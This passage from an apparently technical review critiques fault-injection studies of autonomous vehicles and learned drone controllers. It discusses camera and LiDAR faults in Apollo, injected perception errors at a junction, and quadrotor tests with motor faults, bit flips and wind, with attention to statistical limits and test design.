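- fails to reach the destination that the fault-free car reached

A scenario counts against the fault only if more than five versions cause a violation, because one clean run is weak evidence that the healthy car would always pass. If the healthy car failed one run in 20 by chance and the search tried 30 versions, the probability of more than five chance failures would be about 0.3%, or roughly three scenarios in 1,000. The group ran the whole experiment ten times, with 1,000 scenarios per fault, so chance can't explain the large counts below, though it might explain some of the smallest. Running the search with a zero-strength fault would show how many violations occur without a fault.

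Discarding failed scenarios also removes cases where a fault makes a bad outcome worse, for instance by turning a slight bump into a serious crash.

### Why LiDAR faults did more damage

The table shows in how many of 100 scenarios each fault caused violations, averaged over the ten repetitions:

| Camera fault | Scenarios | LiDAR fault | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Deflection | 95 |
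| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Displacement | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or dirt on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25 | Signals from other cars' LiDARs | 78.6 |
| Mud spots | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow | 22.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Rain | 10.2 | Noise from internal circuits | 51 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 | | |
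| Ice | 2.7 | | |
| Dust | 1.8 | | |
| Deflection | 0.6 | | |
| Displacement | 0.6 | | |
| Lens brightness change | 0.5 | | |
| Internal dirt | 0.4 | | |
| Mist | 0.2 | | |

Even the mildest LiDAR fault caused violations in more scenarios than the worst camera fault. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how Apollo uses its sensors. Apollo relies directly on the object positions measured by the LiDAR to avoid collisions, and uses the camera mainly to help identify objects. The LiDAR still supplies correct distances when the camera is faulty, but the camera can't replace the wrong distances from a faulty LiDAR. DriveFI's search in an older version of Apollo fits this explanation, since it never selected a wrong object class that came from the camera alone.

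Recognizing traffic light colors is the one camera task that LiDAR can't do, and the white balance fault disrupted it. A reddish image made Apollo mistake green lights for red and stop, while a yellowish image made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive on.

Some of the group's other explanations fit the results less well. The group lists both ice and snow among the deposits that block a lot of light, but ice caused violations in 2.7 scenarios and snow in 22.6. It also suggests that Apollo tolerates an ageing LiDAR relatively well because it can rely more on other sensors as the LiDAR deteriorates. But each run injects the fault into a single short scenario, so the runs can't show gradual adaptation, and lost laser beams still caused violations in 60.8 of 100 scenarios.

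The size of the gap also depends on how strong the testers allowed each fault to be, as in benchmarks that corrupt one sensor at a time. Tian and colleagues concede that parameter ranges could affect how easily violations are found, and plan to study the effect. They also argue that the search explores any range thoroughly, but this makes the limits more important, because the search will find the most damaging values within them.

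### Faults that affect both sensors

Tian and colleagues consider it rare for several sensors to fail at once, so they combined faults only when one cause could produce both. A bumpy road can shift the camera and LiDAR together, sleet can cover both, and a high beam can overexpose the camera and saturate the LiDAR. Each sensor normally fills gaps in the other's data, but in strong light both lose the same part of the scene, and the group reports a marked increase in violations.

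Shifting both sensors caused violations in 95.9 of 100 scenarios, hardly more than the 95 for a deflected LiDAR alone. Rain on both sensors caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, compared with 85.8 for rain, snow or dirt on the LiDAR alone. This is odd, because adding a camera fault should not halve the number of scenarios with violations. The LiDAR-only model may have included much heavier deposits, in which case the two figures aren't directly comparable.

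The tested combinations also leave out a common situation, in which camera and LiDAR faults with unrelated causes coincide. A cracked lens may go unreplaced for weeks, and during that time the car will probably meet strong light that disturbs its LiDAR. This combination is worth testing because FADE's camera results depend on a working LiDAR. Possenti and colleagues rate FADE's coverage of combined faults as only partial. Their own collection of 94 injection routines, which also covers radar, has a separate category for faults that interact.

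### Sensor faults compared with generic corruptions

A simpler option would have been to use generic corruption patterns, like those in image benchmarks. Tian and colleagues tried this with a published set of 14 patterns for cameras and LiDAR, 12 of which resemble faults in FADE. They used the same scenarios and the same search, and obtained these averages:

| Generic pattern | Scenarios | Nearest fault in FADE | Scenarios |
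|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial misalignment | 52.5 | Deflection and displacement | 95.9 |
| Impulse noise in LiDAR data | 60.5 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Lost LiDAR signal | 50.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Gaussian noise in LiDAR data | 41.1 | Noise from internal circuits | 51 |
| Rain | 25.8 | Rain on both sensors | 38.7 |
| Image noise | 18.6 | Colour noise | 33.3 |
| Brighter image | 9.6 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
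| Blur | 18.5 | Blur | 25 |
| Darker image | 0.4 | Lens brightness change | 0.5 |
| Fog | 0.3 | Mist | 0.2 |

FADE concludes that its own faults are more effective than the generic patterns. They do produce more violations, but so would any stronger corruption, realistic or not. Showing that the fault models are more accurate would require comparing them with data from sensors that are actually cracked, wet or crooked. The ten problems also rank in almost the same order under the generic patterns, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped, so a developer who just wants to know which problems to look at first would learn much the same from either set.

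A comparison with random parameter values gave a clearer result. The random version found fewer violations with the same faults, scenarios and number of injections. Keeping these the same makes the comparison a fairer test of guided search than DriveFI's.

### Paper, confetti and a flashlight

For the physical tests, the group used a vehicle with a 32-beam LiDAR, a camera and an educational edition of Apollo 6.0. They chose five faults that had caused many violations in simulation and that they could stage without breaking anything. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it to imitate mud, tilted the LiDAR by hand, moved its mounting, or shone a strong flashlight at both sensors. In each round they took ten simulated violations per fault and tried to reproduce them, and they did five rounds:

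| Fault | Lowest round | Average | Highest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Confetti on the lens | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Tilted LiDAR | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Displaced LiDAR | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 80% | 92% | 100% |

In total, 188 of the 250 tests ended in a violation. With only 50 tests per fault, and assuming the cases were independent, the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72% for a covered lens and from 81% to 97% for strong light. Tian and colleagues describe the effects as reliable and deterministic in the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the four in ten covered-lens cases that didn't recur.

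The group used cardboard boxes in place of other road users for safety, and acknowledges this as a limitation. It may have affected the camera tests more than the LiDAR tests, because a box reflects laser light much as a car does but doesn't look like a car or a pedestrian to a camera. The boxes could also have confused Apollo even without sensor faults. Repeating the comparison with a fault-free run on the test track would show how many violations the boxes caused.

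The more serious limitation is that the group restaged only cases that had ended in a violation in simulation. The tests therefore show how often those violations were false alarms (about a quarter of the cases), but not how often the simulator missed a hazard. Mist caused almost no violations in simulation, but nobody drove the real vehicle with a fogged lens to check. The low counts for dust and a displaced camera also come from simulation alone. If the group had restaged fifty cases that passed in simulation and seen no violations, the 3/*n* rule would have put the rate of missed hazards in such cases below 6%.

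Another small study suggests a way to test faults that would damage a sensor. In *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) used software to corrupt the camera images of a real 1:10 scale robot while it followed a lane. This lets a real vehicle drive as if its lens were cracked without anyone breaking it, although the crack is still artificial. They chose their rain and crack pictures by intuition.

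The results also suggest that faults should be tested on a moving vehicle as well as on recorded images. On recorded images, slight colour fringes changed the steering commands more than almost any other fault, but when the robot drove, they caused the smallest deviation from its normal path. The evidence is weak because each driving result comes from a single test of about six seconds with an imprecise position estimate.

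### When stopping counts as failing

A car with a badly tilted LiDAR might detect an obstacle that isn't there, brake and stay stopped. This is a reasonable response to a broken sensor on a quiet street, though it would be dangerous in a motorway lane. FADE records the stop as a violation because the car doesn't reach its destination, and its violation counts don't distinguish stops from collisions.

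The search can even favour faults that stop the car. The fault-free car keeps driving, so its distance from the stopped car grows with every time step, which raises the deviation score. Versions of a fault that halt the car can therefore survive into the next generation without adding any risk of a collision. Tian and colleagues say they recorded whether violations occurred and left their severity for later work, so the 95 scenarios for a deflected LiDAR could be mostly crashes, mostly halts or anything in between.

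Ceccarelli and Secci's earlier campaign in the CARLA simulator shows why it helps to count collisions separately. They tested a camera-only network in 2,700 runs, 150 without a camera failure and 150 with each of 17 camera failures. A run succeeded if the car arrived before a time limit, so here too a run was unsuccessful if the car stopped and stayed there. In a few runs, the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again. They also counted collisions, and ranking the camera failures by collisions gave a different order from ranking them by success rate.

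There were four collisions in the fault-free runs, five with a single dead pixel and six with faint stripes across the image. Blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a black image were the most harmful. Some runs succeeded even with a black image, because the destination was straight ahead and nothing was in the way.

The fault-free runs in this campaign used the same starting positions for traffic, so they show whether a failure made collisions more common, though not which particular collisions it caused. Tian and colleagues are therefore too harsh in objecting that the campaign didn't verify whether the injected failures had caused the violations. The other objection, that a camera-only system can't benefit from a LiDAR, is sound. A broken lens was among the worst failures for the camera-only car, while Apollo drove without a counted violation in about two thirds of the scenarios,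 even with a search for the most harmful cracks.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) reports a later CARLA campaign that corrupted the driving network's neurons and weights instead of simulating camera failures.

### Why the counts are not risks

A failure mode and effects analysis normally ends by ranking failures by risk, which combines the likelihood of each failure with the severity of its effects. Ceccarelli and Secci left out the ranking because they found no reference data to base it on. FADE doesn't supply that data, since it has neither frequencies for its faults nor a measure of severity.

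FADE's count is higher for a cracked lens than for rain on the lens, but accounting for how often each fault occurs could reverse that ranking. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car spends 5% of its driving time with rain on the lens and 0.1% with a cracked lens. If FADE's counts were probabilities of a violation, rain would contribute 5% × 10.2% = 0.51% and the cracked lens 0.1% × 34.2% = 0.03%. Rain would then be the greater problem by a factor of about 15.

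Even this calculation is too generous, because a scenario counts if the search finds six harmful versions of the fault, however unusual they are. The worst version can be much more harmful than a typical one. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests with 16 images of scratched lenses, one detector, based on ResNet50, scored 88% on clean images, 82% on average with scratches, and 60% with the worst scratch. A search favors the worst scratch, while a car on the road with a scratched lens will usually have one of the others.

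The scenarios are also busier than ordinary driving because every other road user must share a stretch of road with the car. To estimate a hazard rate, an engineer could keep FADE's injection software but would have to replace the genetic algorithm with representative sampling.

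## Injecting perception errors directly into the planner's input

FADE's results depend on how Apollo combines its camera and LiDAR, so they don't apply to a car with different sensors. Nascimento and colleagues avoid this dependence by leaving out the sensors and the detection network. They take the correct list of surrounding vehicles from a simulator, introduce an error and pass the list to the planner. DriveFI also corrupted such lists, as one of many targets. Nascimento's team simulated 9,661 crossings with injected errors and 8,695 without, and the odds of a collision were about three times as high with the errors. The experiment shows which perception errors one planner handles badly at one junction, but not how often a real detector makes them. Other researchers have tried to estimate that frequency by fitting error models to recorded detector output.

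### Six errors at one junction

The simulated car starts 250 m from a junction without traffic lights and has to cross a one-way street. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left, starting from rest about 270 m away and accelerating to 54 km/h. The planner predicts the gaps in this traffic and sends the car across when it finds one long enough. A run ends when the car crosses, collides or stops permanently because no suitable gap came.

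| Error | What the planner receives | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list without one of the real vehicles | First, second or third vehicle |
| Blind region | A list without any vehicle in one strip of the view | Strip 40°, 50° or 60° wide, on the left |
| Phantom object | A list with a vehicle that doesn't exist | Three versions |
| Angular drift | Vehicle positions turned by a fixed angle | 5°, 10°, 20° or 25°, left or right |
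| Linear drift | Distances to the junction that are all too long or all too short | Random error of up to 100%, the same for every vehicle |
| Latency | An outdated list | 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old |

Each of these 20 settings ran with error probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and with both intermittent and permanent errors, which makes 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. For an intermittent error, the program randomly turns the error on or off in every control cycle, about 69 times a second. For a permanent error, it does this once at the start, and the result holds for the whole run.

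### What the odds ratios mean

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Without injection, the odds of a collision were about 0.013. (Nascimento and colleagues round this to 0.01, but their standard error implies 0.013, or about 112 collisions.) Missed detection has an odds ratio of 5.20, so the odds with that error were 5.20 × 0.013 = 0.0676. The probability of a collision was 0.0676/1.0676, or 6.3%, compared with 1.3% without injection.

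Because collisions were rare, the probability of a collision rose by almost the same factor as the odds. The two factors differ much more for common events. For example, an odds ratio of 5.20 would raise a probability of 50% to only 84%.

The collision probabilities below come from the same calculation. The last column shows how much closer the car came to the nearest vehicle on average, compared with 8.62 m without injection.

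| Error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Collision probability | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

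The two errors that only remove vehicles from the list caused the most collisions. Phantom objects may be a bigger problem than their odds ratio reflects, because a car that waits forever for a nonexistent vehicle never collides. FADE counted such halts as violations. This study doesn't count them as failures, although Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies record unsuccessful crossings.

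The averages hide large differences within each type. An angular drift of 25° to the right had an odds ratio of 7.23, while no drift to the left had a significant effect, probably because all the traffic came from one side. A delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a vehicle at full speed covers almost 9 m, tripled the odds of a collision, but half that delay had no significant effect.

The averages also include many runs in which no error occurred. Across the five probabilities, a permanent error was present in only about 18% of the runs assigned to it. The permanent conditions together had an odds ratio of 3.86, which corresponds to a collision probability of 4.8%. If the runs without an error ended in a collision as rarely as the baseline runs, then about one in five of the runs with an error must have ended in a collision.

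### Linear drift and the missing metre and a half

The interval for linear drift includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result isn't statistically significant. The interval also includes an almost threefold increase in the odds, so the result doesn't show that linear drift is harmless. The results are compatible with a probability anywhere from 0.9% to 3.4%.

The sample was too small to narrow this down. Linear drift had one setting and therefore only about 500 runs. These produced about nine collisions, compared with the six expected at the baseline rate. The team would have needed roughly 6,000 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 46% increase in the odds of a collision.

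The design of the error may also have weakened its effect. In about half of the draws, all vehicles appear farther away than they are and the gaps between them look longer, so the car is more likely to cross too early. In the other half, the gaps look shorter, so the car is more likely to wait. Separate results for the two directions might have shown a clear danger in one of them.

The average closest distance nevertheless fell by 1.52 m, with an interval of 1.41 to 1.64 m. Part of the contrast is statistical, because distance is measured in every run and collisions are very rare. Nascimento and colleagues interpret the shorter distance as a latent risk that could lead to collisions in denser traffic.

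The distance hardly depended on how often the errors occurred. On average, the car came 1.62 m closer than in the baseline with an error probability of 1%, and 1.77 m closer with 50%. For permanent errors, the loss is too large for the injections to explain. About 82% of those runs had no error and should have matched the baseline. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in all the others, the average could have fallen by only 1.57 m, but it fell by 1.73 m. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without injection. Until someone finds out what it was, the distances are poor evidence about any of the six errors.

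The collision results look sounder because they do depend on the error probability. The odds ratio was 0.64 at 1% (not significantly different from 1), 2.36 at 10% and 8.53 at 50%.

### The case for skipping the sensors, and the case against

Because injecting errors directly into the planner's input works with any sensor or network, testers can study errors that nobody has yet traced to a cause. An injected error can't be masked before it reaches the planner, so every run with an injected error tests the planner's response. The method also takes little computing power. Nascimento and colleagues ran all their simulations on a consumer laptop.

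Such tests have also been proposed for regulators, who have limited insight into manufacturers' software, but a regulator would still need access to the planner's input. The method also needs a list of detected objects to alter, and a network that maps camera images directly to a steering command doesn't produce one.

The main weakness is that the odds ratios come from one junction, one traffic pattern and a simple planner that looks for gaps. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge this and expect only the error types and the injection method to carry over to other systems.

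A ranking of perception errors by danger may hold for only one planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares lower-compute and higher-compute perception in 1,440 situations from nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners. Switching to higher-compute perception changed the safety score of a planner called IDM in only five situations. A second planner, PDM-Closed, was more sensitive, and higher-compute perception made its score worse in 44% of the situations where the score changed.

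The 25° angle and the 50% probability are also invented, and a real detector's errors might be milder or much worse. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) compares perfect input with actual detector errors in the CARLA simulator. When the controllers received the true positions, all 54 scenarios ended safely. With a learned perception module, 45 of the same scenarios ended in a collision, a lane departure or a similar failure. These scenarios differ too much from the junction for a direct comparison, but the result shows that testing with perfect input can miss most of a system's problems.

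### Copying the errors of a real detector

Perception error models address the objection that injected errors are invented. A model takes the true positions of all objects from the simulator and returns the object list that a particular set of sensors and software would probably have produced. *CoPEM* (2022) describes one part of the model that determines whether an object appears on the list and another that samples an error for properties such as its position. According to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), this makes simulations more realistic and takes little computation because it avoids simulating the sensors in detail.

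Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues built such a model for Apollo in *PEM* (2023). They replayed the nuScenes recordings, 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the annotated positions. They divided the car's surroundings into cells 30° wide and 10 m deep and estimated seven numbers for each cell at each of four visibility levels. Five describe the position error. The other two are the probability that a detected object stays detected at the next time step and the probability that a missed object reappears.

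They fitted separate models for the camera alone, the LiDAR alone and the full set of sensors, and ran each one 500 times in each of three scenarios. The car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, but never with the other two. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem.

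The scenario also made a large difference here. When the car followed a slow vehicle before the pedestrian stepped out, the share of close calls with the camera model fell to 59% because the car was driving more slowly.

The nuScenes annotations come twice a second, so a model fitted to them can't reproduce misses much shorter than half a second. It also can't produce phantom objects, because it only alters objects that exist. If the LiDAR model's errors match the real ones, 500 runs without a close call limit the probability of one in that scenario to 0.6% by the 3/*n* rule, but the match needs evidence. Piazzoni and colleagues say proper validation would require physical tests to check that a real car behaves as it does with the model. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

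### When one image in ten fails

The two detection probabilities in each cell allow for consecutive misses, which often occur in fog. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which fourteen consecutive misses are enough to cause a crash as a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that remembers objects from one image to the next, drops the vehicle after the first nine misses, and five more lead to the crash.

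Suppose a detector misses the stopped vehicle in 10% of images. (This rate and the probabilities that follow are invented.) If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the vehicle in all of 14 given images is 0.1^14, or one in 100 trillion.

Now suppose that the misses cluster. After a miss, the next image also fails with a probability of 95%, so a series of misses lasts 20 images on average. After a successful detection, the next image fails with a probability of only 0.56%. The overall miss rate is the probability of losing the vehicle divided by the sum of the probabilities of losing and regaining it:

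**0.0056 / (0.0056 + 0.05) ≈ 10%**

The first of the 14 images fails with a probability of 0.1, and each of the next 13 with a probability of 0.95. The probability of missing all 14 is

**0.1 × 0.95^13 ≈ 5.1%**

Both detectors would get the same score on a benchmark of single images, but the second would crash in about one approach in 20.

The intermittent errors at the junction resemble the first detector, while the permanent errors are an extreme version of the second. Both forms were active for about the same share of the time on average, but the odds ratio was 2.34 (1.83 to 3.01) for intermittent errors and 3.86 (3.08 to 4.87) for permanent ones. Most real detectors probably lie between the two, and finding out where requires recordings.

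Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, separately varied the rate and duration of missed detections while Apollo followed another vehicle. Raising the detection rate above about 75% prevented no further collisions. The duration of the misses mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each miss was short.

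A safety case can set limits on patterns of errors as well as on the average miss rate. *The missing link* (2021) bases its safety argument on hazardous patterns of this kind, such as a failure to detect an object within 20 m of the car.

Scattered errors are not always safer, though. In another of the 2020 experiments, the detector found a jaywalking pedestrian in every image, but the tracker sometimes failed to match her to the previous image and treated her as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed or predict that she would cross its path, and it didn't brake.

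## Learned flight controllers under motor faults and wind

A flight controller's wrong command changes the position and speed from which it makes its next decision, so its errors can shrink or grow over time, whereas a detector's mistake on a recorded image doesn't change the next image. Learned controllers have done well in simulated campaigns with weak motors and strong wind, though mostly against faults like those in their training. Such results show that the training worked, but testers have to go outside the training range to learn about unforeseen faults. To estimate a failure rate, they also need to know how likely each disturbance is.

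### Old measurements and bad moments

Whether a measurement delay is dangerous depends on the size of the controller's corrections as well as the length of the delay. In an invented example that ignores momentum, a drone hovers 1 m from its target, and its controller at each step moves it toward the target by the measured distance. With a current measurement, the drone reaches the target in one step. If the measurement is two steps old, the controller keeps correcting an error that is already gone, and the drone's position relative to the target runs through 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 m. With corrections half as large, the drone would settle on the target despite the same delay.

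The timing of a fault can matter as much as its type. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used flight programs that don't rely on learning. When the inertial sensors fail at normal altitude, ArduPilot can fly home by GPS. When they fail at the end of a landing, less than 2 m above the ground, it tries to do the same and crashes, because GPS altitude is too imprecise that close to the ground.

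A drone with seven sensors, each read a thousand times a second, has more than 100,000 possible fault injections per second of flight. Avis concentrates its injections on the moments when the software changes flight mode, such as from cruising to landing. It found 2.4 times as many unsafe conditions per simulation as a Bayesian fault-selection method like DriveFI's. It also found ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed. However, it only simulates sensors that stop working and report their own failure, so the results don't cover noisy or late readings.

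### A motor that loses thrust

*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually prefers those that earn a high score, here for hovering close to a target.

The fault makes one motor turn 10% to 20% slower than commanded. Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so the motor loses 19% to 36% of its thrust. An uncorrected 30% thrust loss would tilt the Crazyflie, a 27 g research drone, by about 9° in a tenth of a second and 38° in two tenths, according to a rough calculation from the group's figures. The controller makes 30 decisions a second, so it makes only three in the first tenth.

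A conventional PID controller, which the group tuned for flight without faults, produces most of the command. It responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The learned policy adds a correction of at most 20% of the PID command. A third component, the adaptation module, uses the last second of motion and commands to estimate properties of the aircraft that the policy needs, such as its mass. In training, the module learns to reproduce the output of another network that receives the true values.

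The 20% limit prevents a bad policy from overriding the conventional controller, but it also restricts how much of a fault the policy can correct. If the limit applies to motor speed, the policy can compensate for a thrust loss of up to about 30%. At a 36% loss, it can restore only about 92% of the thrust, and the conventional controller has to supply the rest.

Each entry below gives the success rate and the root-mean-square position error over 100 runs:

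| Controller | Crazyflie (27 g) | Heavier drone (40.5 g) | Lighter drone (18.9 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 95%, 0.129 m | 91%, 0.165 m | 96%, 0.109 m |
| Same, with an older adaptation module | 86%, 0.153 m | 85%, 0.182 m | 87%, 0.136 m |
| PID alone | 53%, 1.220 m | 55%, 1.340 m | 45%, 1.286 m |
| No fault | 100%, 0.063 m | 100%, 0.074 m | 100%, 0.057 m |

All of these runs used the PyBullet simulator. It isn't clear how strong the fault was, because Kim and colleagues describe it both as a 30% thrust loss in motor 2 and as a random draw from the whole range. The advantage over PID is far too large to be due to chance. The advantage over the older module is less certain, and on the heavier drone alone it could be due to chance, although it appears on all three aircraft.

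A run counts as a success if the drone stays within 0.173 m of the target for one second. This rule is lenient for a persistent fault, since a drone could pass and then drift off. In the example flights, the PID-controlled drone crashed after about seven seconds, so a rule that covered the whole flight would be more reliable.

The new adaptation module reproduced the target values about 50 times more accurately than the older one, yet the success rate rose by only six to nine percentage points. The policy may therefore depend only weakly on the module's estimate. The group didn't report a test with the module switched off, which would have shown how much it contributes. They also didn't compare the method with a conventional controller designed for motor faults.

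### Hovering on three propellers

Kim and colleagues excluded complete motor failure. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (Habib, Maqsood and ud Din, 2025) covers this case in MATLAB simulations without wind. Two of a quadrotor's propellers turn clockwise and two counterclockwise, so their twisting forces cancel. If one stops, the drone starts to spin.

Habib and colleagues' first controller uses a model of the drone to compare possible actions at every step. Its normal goal is to hold altitude. When the spin exceeds 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second, it lets the drone drop briefly, shutting down two propellers and running the third at full speed to slow the spin, and then climbs back. The paper reports 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) of hovering in its results, but only "up to 10 minutes" in its conclusion.

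The second controller is a neural network trained with DDPG. It hovered for 170 seconds, the full length of a training episode, but the published flight is the best of about 130,000 episodes. The flight shows that some sequence of commands can keep the simulated aircraft hovering for that long, but not how often the trained network would find one.

The group also started five runs with the drone moving at 5 m/s or tilted by about 20°. In all five, the drone started at an altitude of 100 m and stayed between 90 and 102 m. Even if the starting conditions had been drawn at random and tested on a single controller, five runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The drone also drifted up to 15 m sideways, which is acceptable over an empty field but not beside a building. The pass/fail rule allows this drift because only altitude counts.

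Habib and colleagues start their runs with one propeller already gone and the three-propeller controller active, so the runs omit the time a real drone would need to detect the failure. They plan experiments on a real quadrotor and a comparison with conventional controllers. The comparison matters because their survey of earlier work lists a conventional method from 2011 that kept a spinning drone in the air for 300 seconds.

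### One flipped bit in a whole flight

A fault in the onboard computer can also affect the motors. Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *MAVFI*, flipped one bit in the result of a computing instruction during each simulated flight. Their drone built a map from camera data, planned a path around obstacles and followed it with a PID controller. These are conventional algorithms, but a drone with a learned controller may use similar mapping and planning software.

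The group flew 100 missions without a fault in each of four environments, and 300 with one:

| Environment | Success without fault | Success with one bit flip | Increase in longest flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 73.8% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 93.3% |

The flight times cover only successful missions. They still matter for safety, because a drone that takes nearly twice as long may run out of battery in service.

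One bit flip reduced the success rate from 95% to 88%, averaged over the four environments. DriveFI's 2,400 bit flips in a driving system caused no hazards. The results probably differ in part because the studies define failure differently, since a drone that can't find its way fails the mission without hitting anything. How long the error lasts may also matter, because a corrupted waypoint stays in the flight plan until the drone replans, while the driving system recomputed its commands many times a second.

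Bit flips in planning and control did more damage than most flips in perception, as they did in driving software. If a flip erases one occupied cell from the obstacle map, for example, the neighbouring cells still show the obstacle. The exception in perception was the collision check, where a false alarm can trigger replanning.

The group injected the same number of flips into each stage, so the averages don't give a failure rate for flips that strike at random times. One map update takes about 289 milliseconds, one path calculation 83 and one control calculation less than half a millisecond. Most random flips would probably hit the slower stages, depending on how often each stage runs. To estimate the failure rate, an engineer would have to weight each stage's results by its computing time.

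Hsiao and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognise implausible changes in the drone's internal data and trigger a new control calculation. The network raised the success rate among dense obstacles to 84.7%, almost the rate without faults. It learned only from fault-free flights, so nobody had to list the faults in advance. But the bit flips in this campaign were isolated, and recalculating would not help if a defect also corrupted the new result.

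### Wind and a baseline that couldn't fly

Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, asked how realistic the wind has to be in training. He trained learned controllers in five kinds of simulated wind, tested each in all five and made 7,290 test flights. The most realistic wind came from a detailed simulation of air flowing over the ground. The table gives crash rates for a 0.83 kg racing drone without wind and in this realistic wind, at a mean speed of 8 m/s:

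| Controller | No wind | Realistic wind |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without wind | 6% | 10% |
| Learned with single gusts | 0% | 2% |
| Learned with random turbulence | 8% | 14% |
| Learned with turbulence and vortices | 2% | 0% |
| Learned with realistic wind | 4% | 0% |
| PID | 0% | 100% |
| Geometric controller | 0% | 0% |

The PID-controlled drone crashed 0.2 seconds into the flight, even in wind of 4 m/s, but this does not prove that learning makes a drone robust. Huang attributes the crash to gains that suited a 27 g drone and that he had not adjusted for a drone thirty times heavier. The geometric controller is also conventional, but Huang tuned it once for the racing drone, and it never crashed. In wind, it also stayed closer to the target than any learned controller.

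Some learned controllers crashed even in still air, so wind explains only part of the 14%. Each table entry covers 50 flights by five separately trained networks, so one badly trained network could account for most of the crashes.

Huang's crash rates don't support his conclusion that training with single gusts works best in every test wind. In three of the five winds, training with turbulence and vortices produced no crashes and gust training produced 2%, a difference of one crash in 50 flights. His broader finding, that the realism of the training wind hardly mattered for this drone, is better supported. No learned controller needed the motors' full thrust, so the test was not very demanding.

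A 27 g drone had much more trouble. An 8 m/s wind accelerates it at roughly 8 m/s², compared with about 0.5 m/s² for the racer. In random turbulence at that speed, the learned controllers crashed in 36% to 58% of flights, and the one trained without wind crashed least often. A low crash rate for one aircraft therefore doesn't imply a low rate for a lighter one with similar control software.

All these wind tests were simulated. *GustPilot* (2026) describes real flights of a 50 g Crazyflie through the airflow of fans, at up to 7 m/s. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the drone had much less sensor error than it would outdoors.

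### Why the test range has to differ from the training range

Developers usually train these controllers on randomised faults and disturbances, changing the wind, aircraft mass or motor fault for each training flight so that the policy can't overfit to one situation. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a conservative compromise, because a policy without information about the current disturbance has to act in a way that suits all of them. Adaptation modules are meant to avoid this compromise by estimating the current conditions.

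If a test draws motor faults and wind from the same ranges as training, it measures how well the policy learned those ranges. This is useful because a controller that fails isn't worth testing further. But the test doesn't measure how well the controller tolerates conditions it wasn't trained on, and the same is true of testing a vision model on image corruptions used in its training.

Kim and colleagues varied the aircraft's physical properties by up to 20% in training, then tested drones that were 50% heavier and 30% lighter. The faults, however, ranged from 10% to 20% speed loss in both training and testing. The results therefore support the group's claim of stability "even beyond the training distribution" for changes to the aircraft, but not for faults.

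Testing larger faults would show where the controller stops working and whether it fails gradually or suddenly. The Crazyflie's four motors can lift 2.25 times its weight, so a weak motor can carry its quarter of the weight until it has lost about 56% of its thrust. The largest loss tested was 36%. Between 36% and 56%, a normal hover is still physically possible, so a crash would be caused by the controller. Beyond 56%, the drone would have to hover differently, for instance by spinning.

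A fault that makes thrust rise and fall several times a second could cause errors in an adaptation module that bases its estimate on the last full second, even if the loss of thrust never exceeds 36%.

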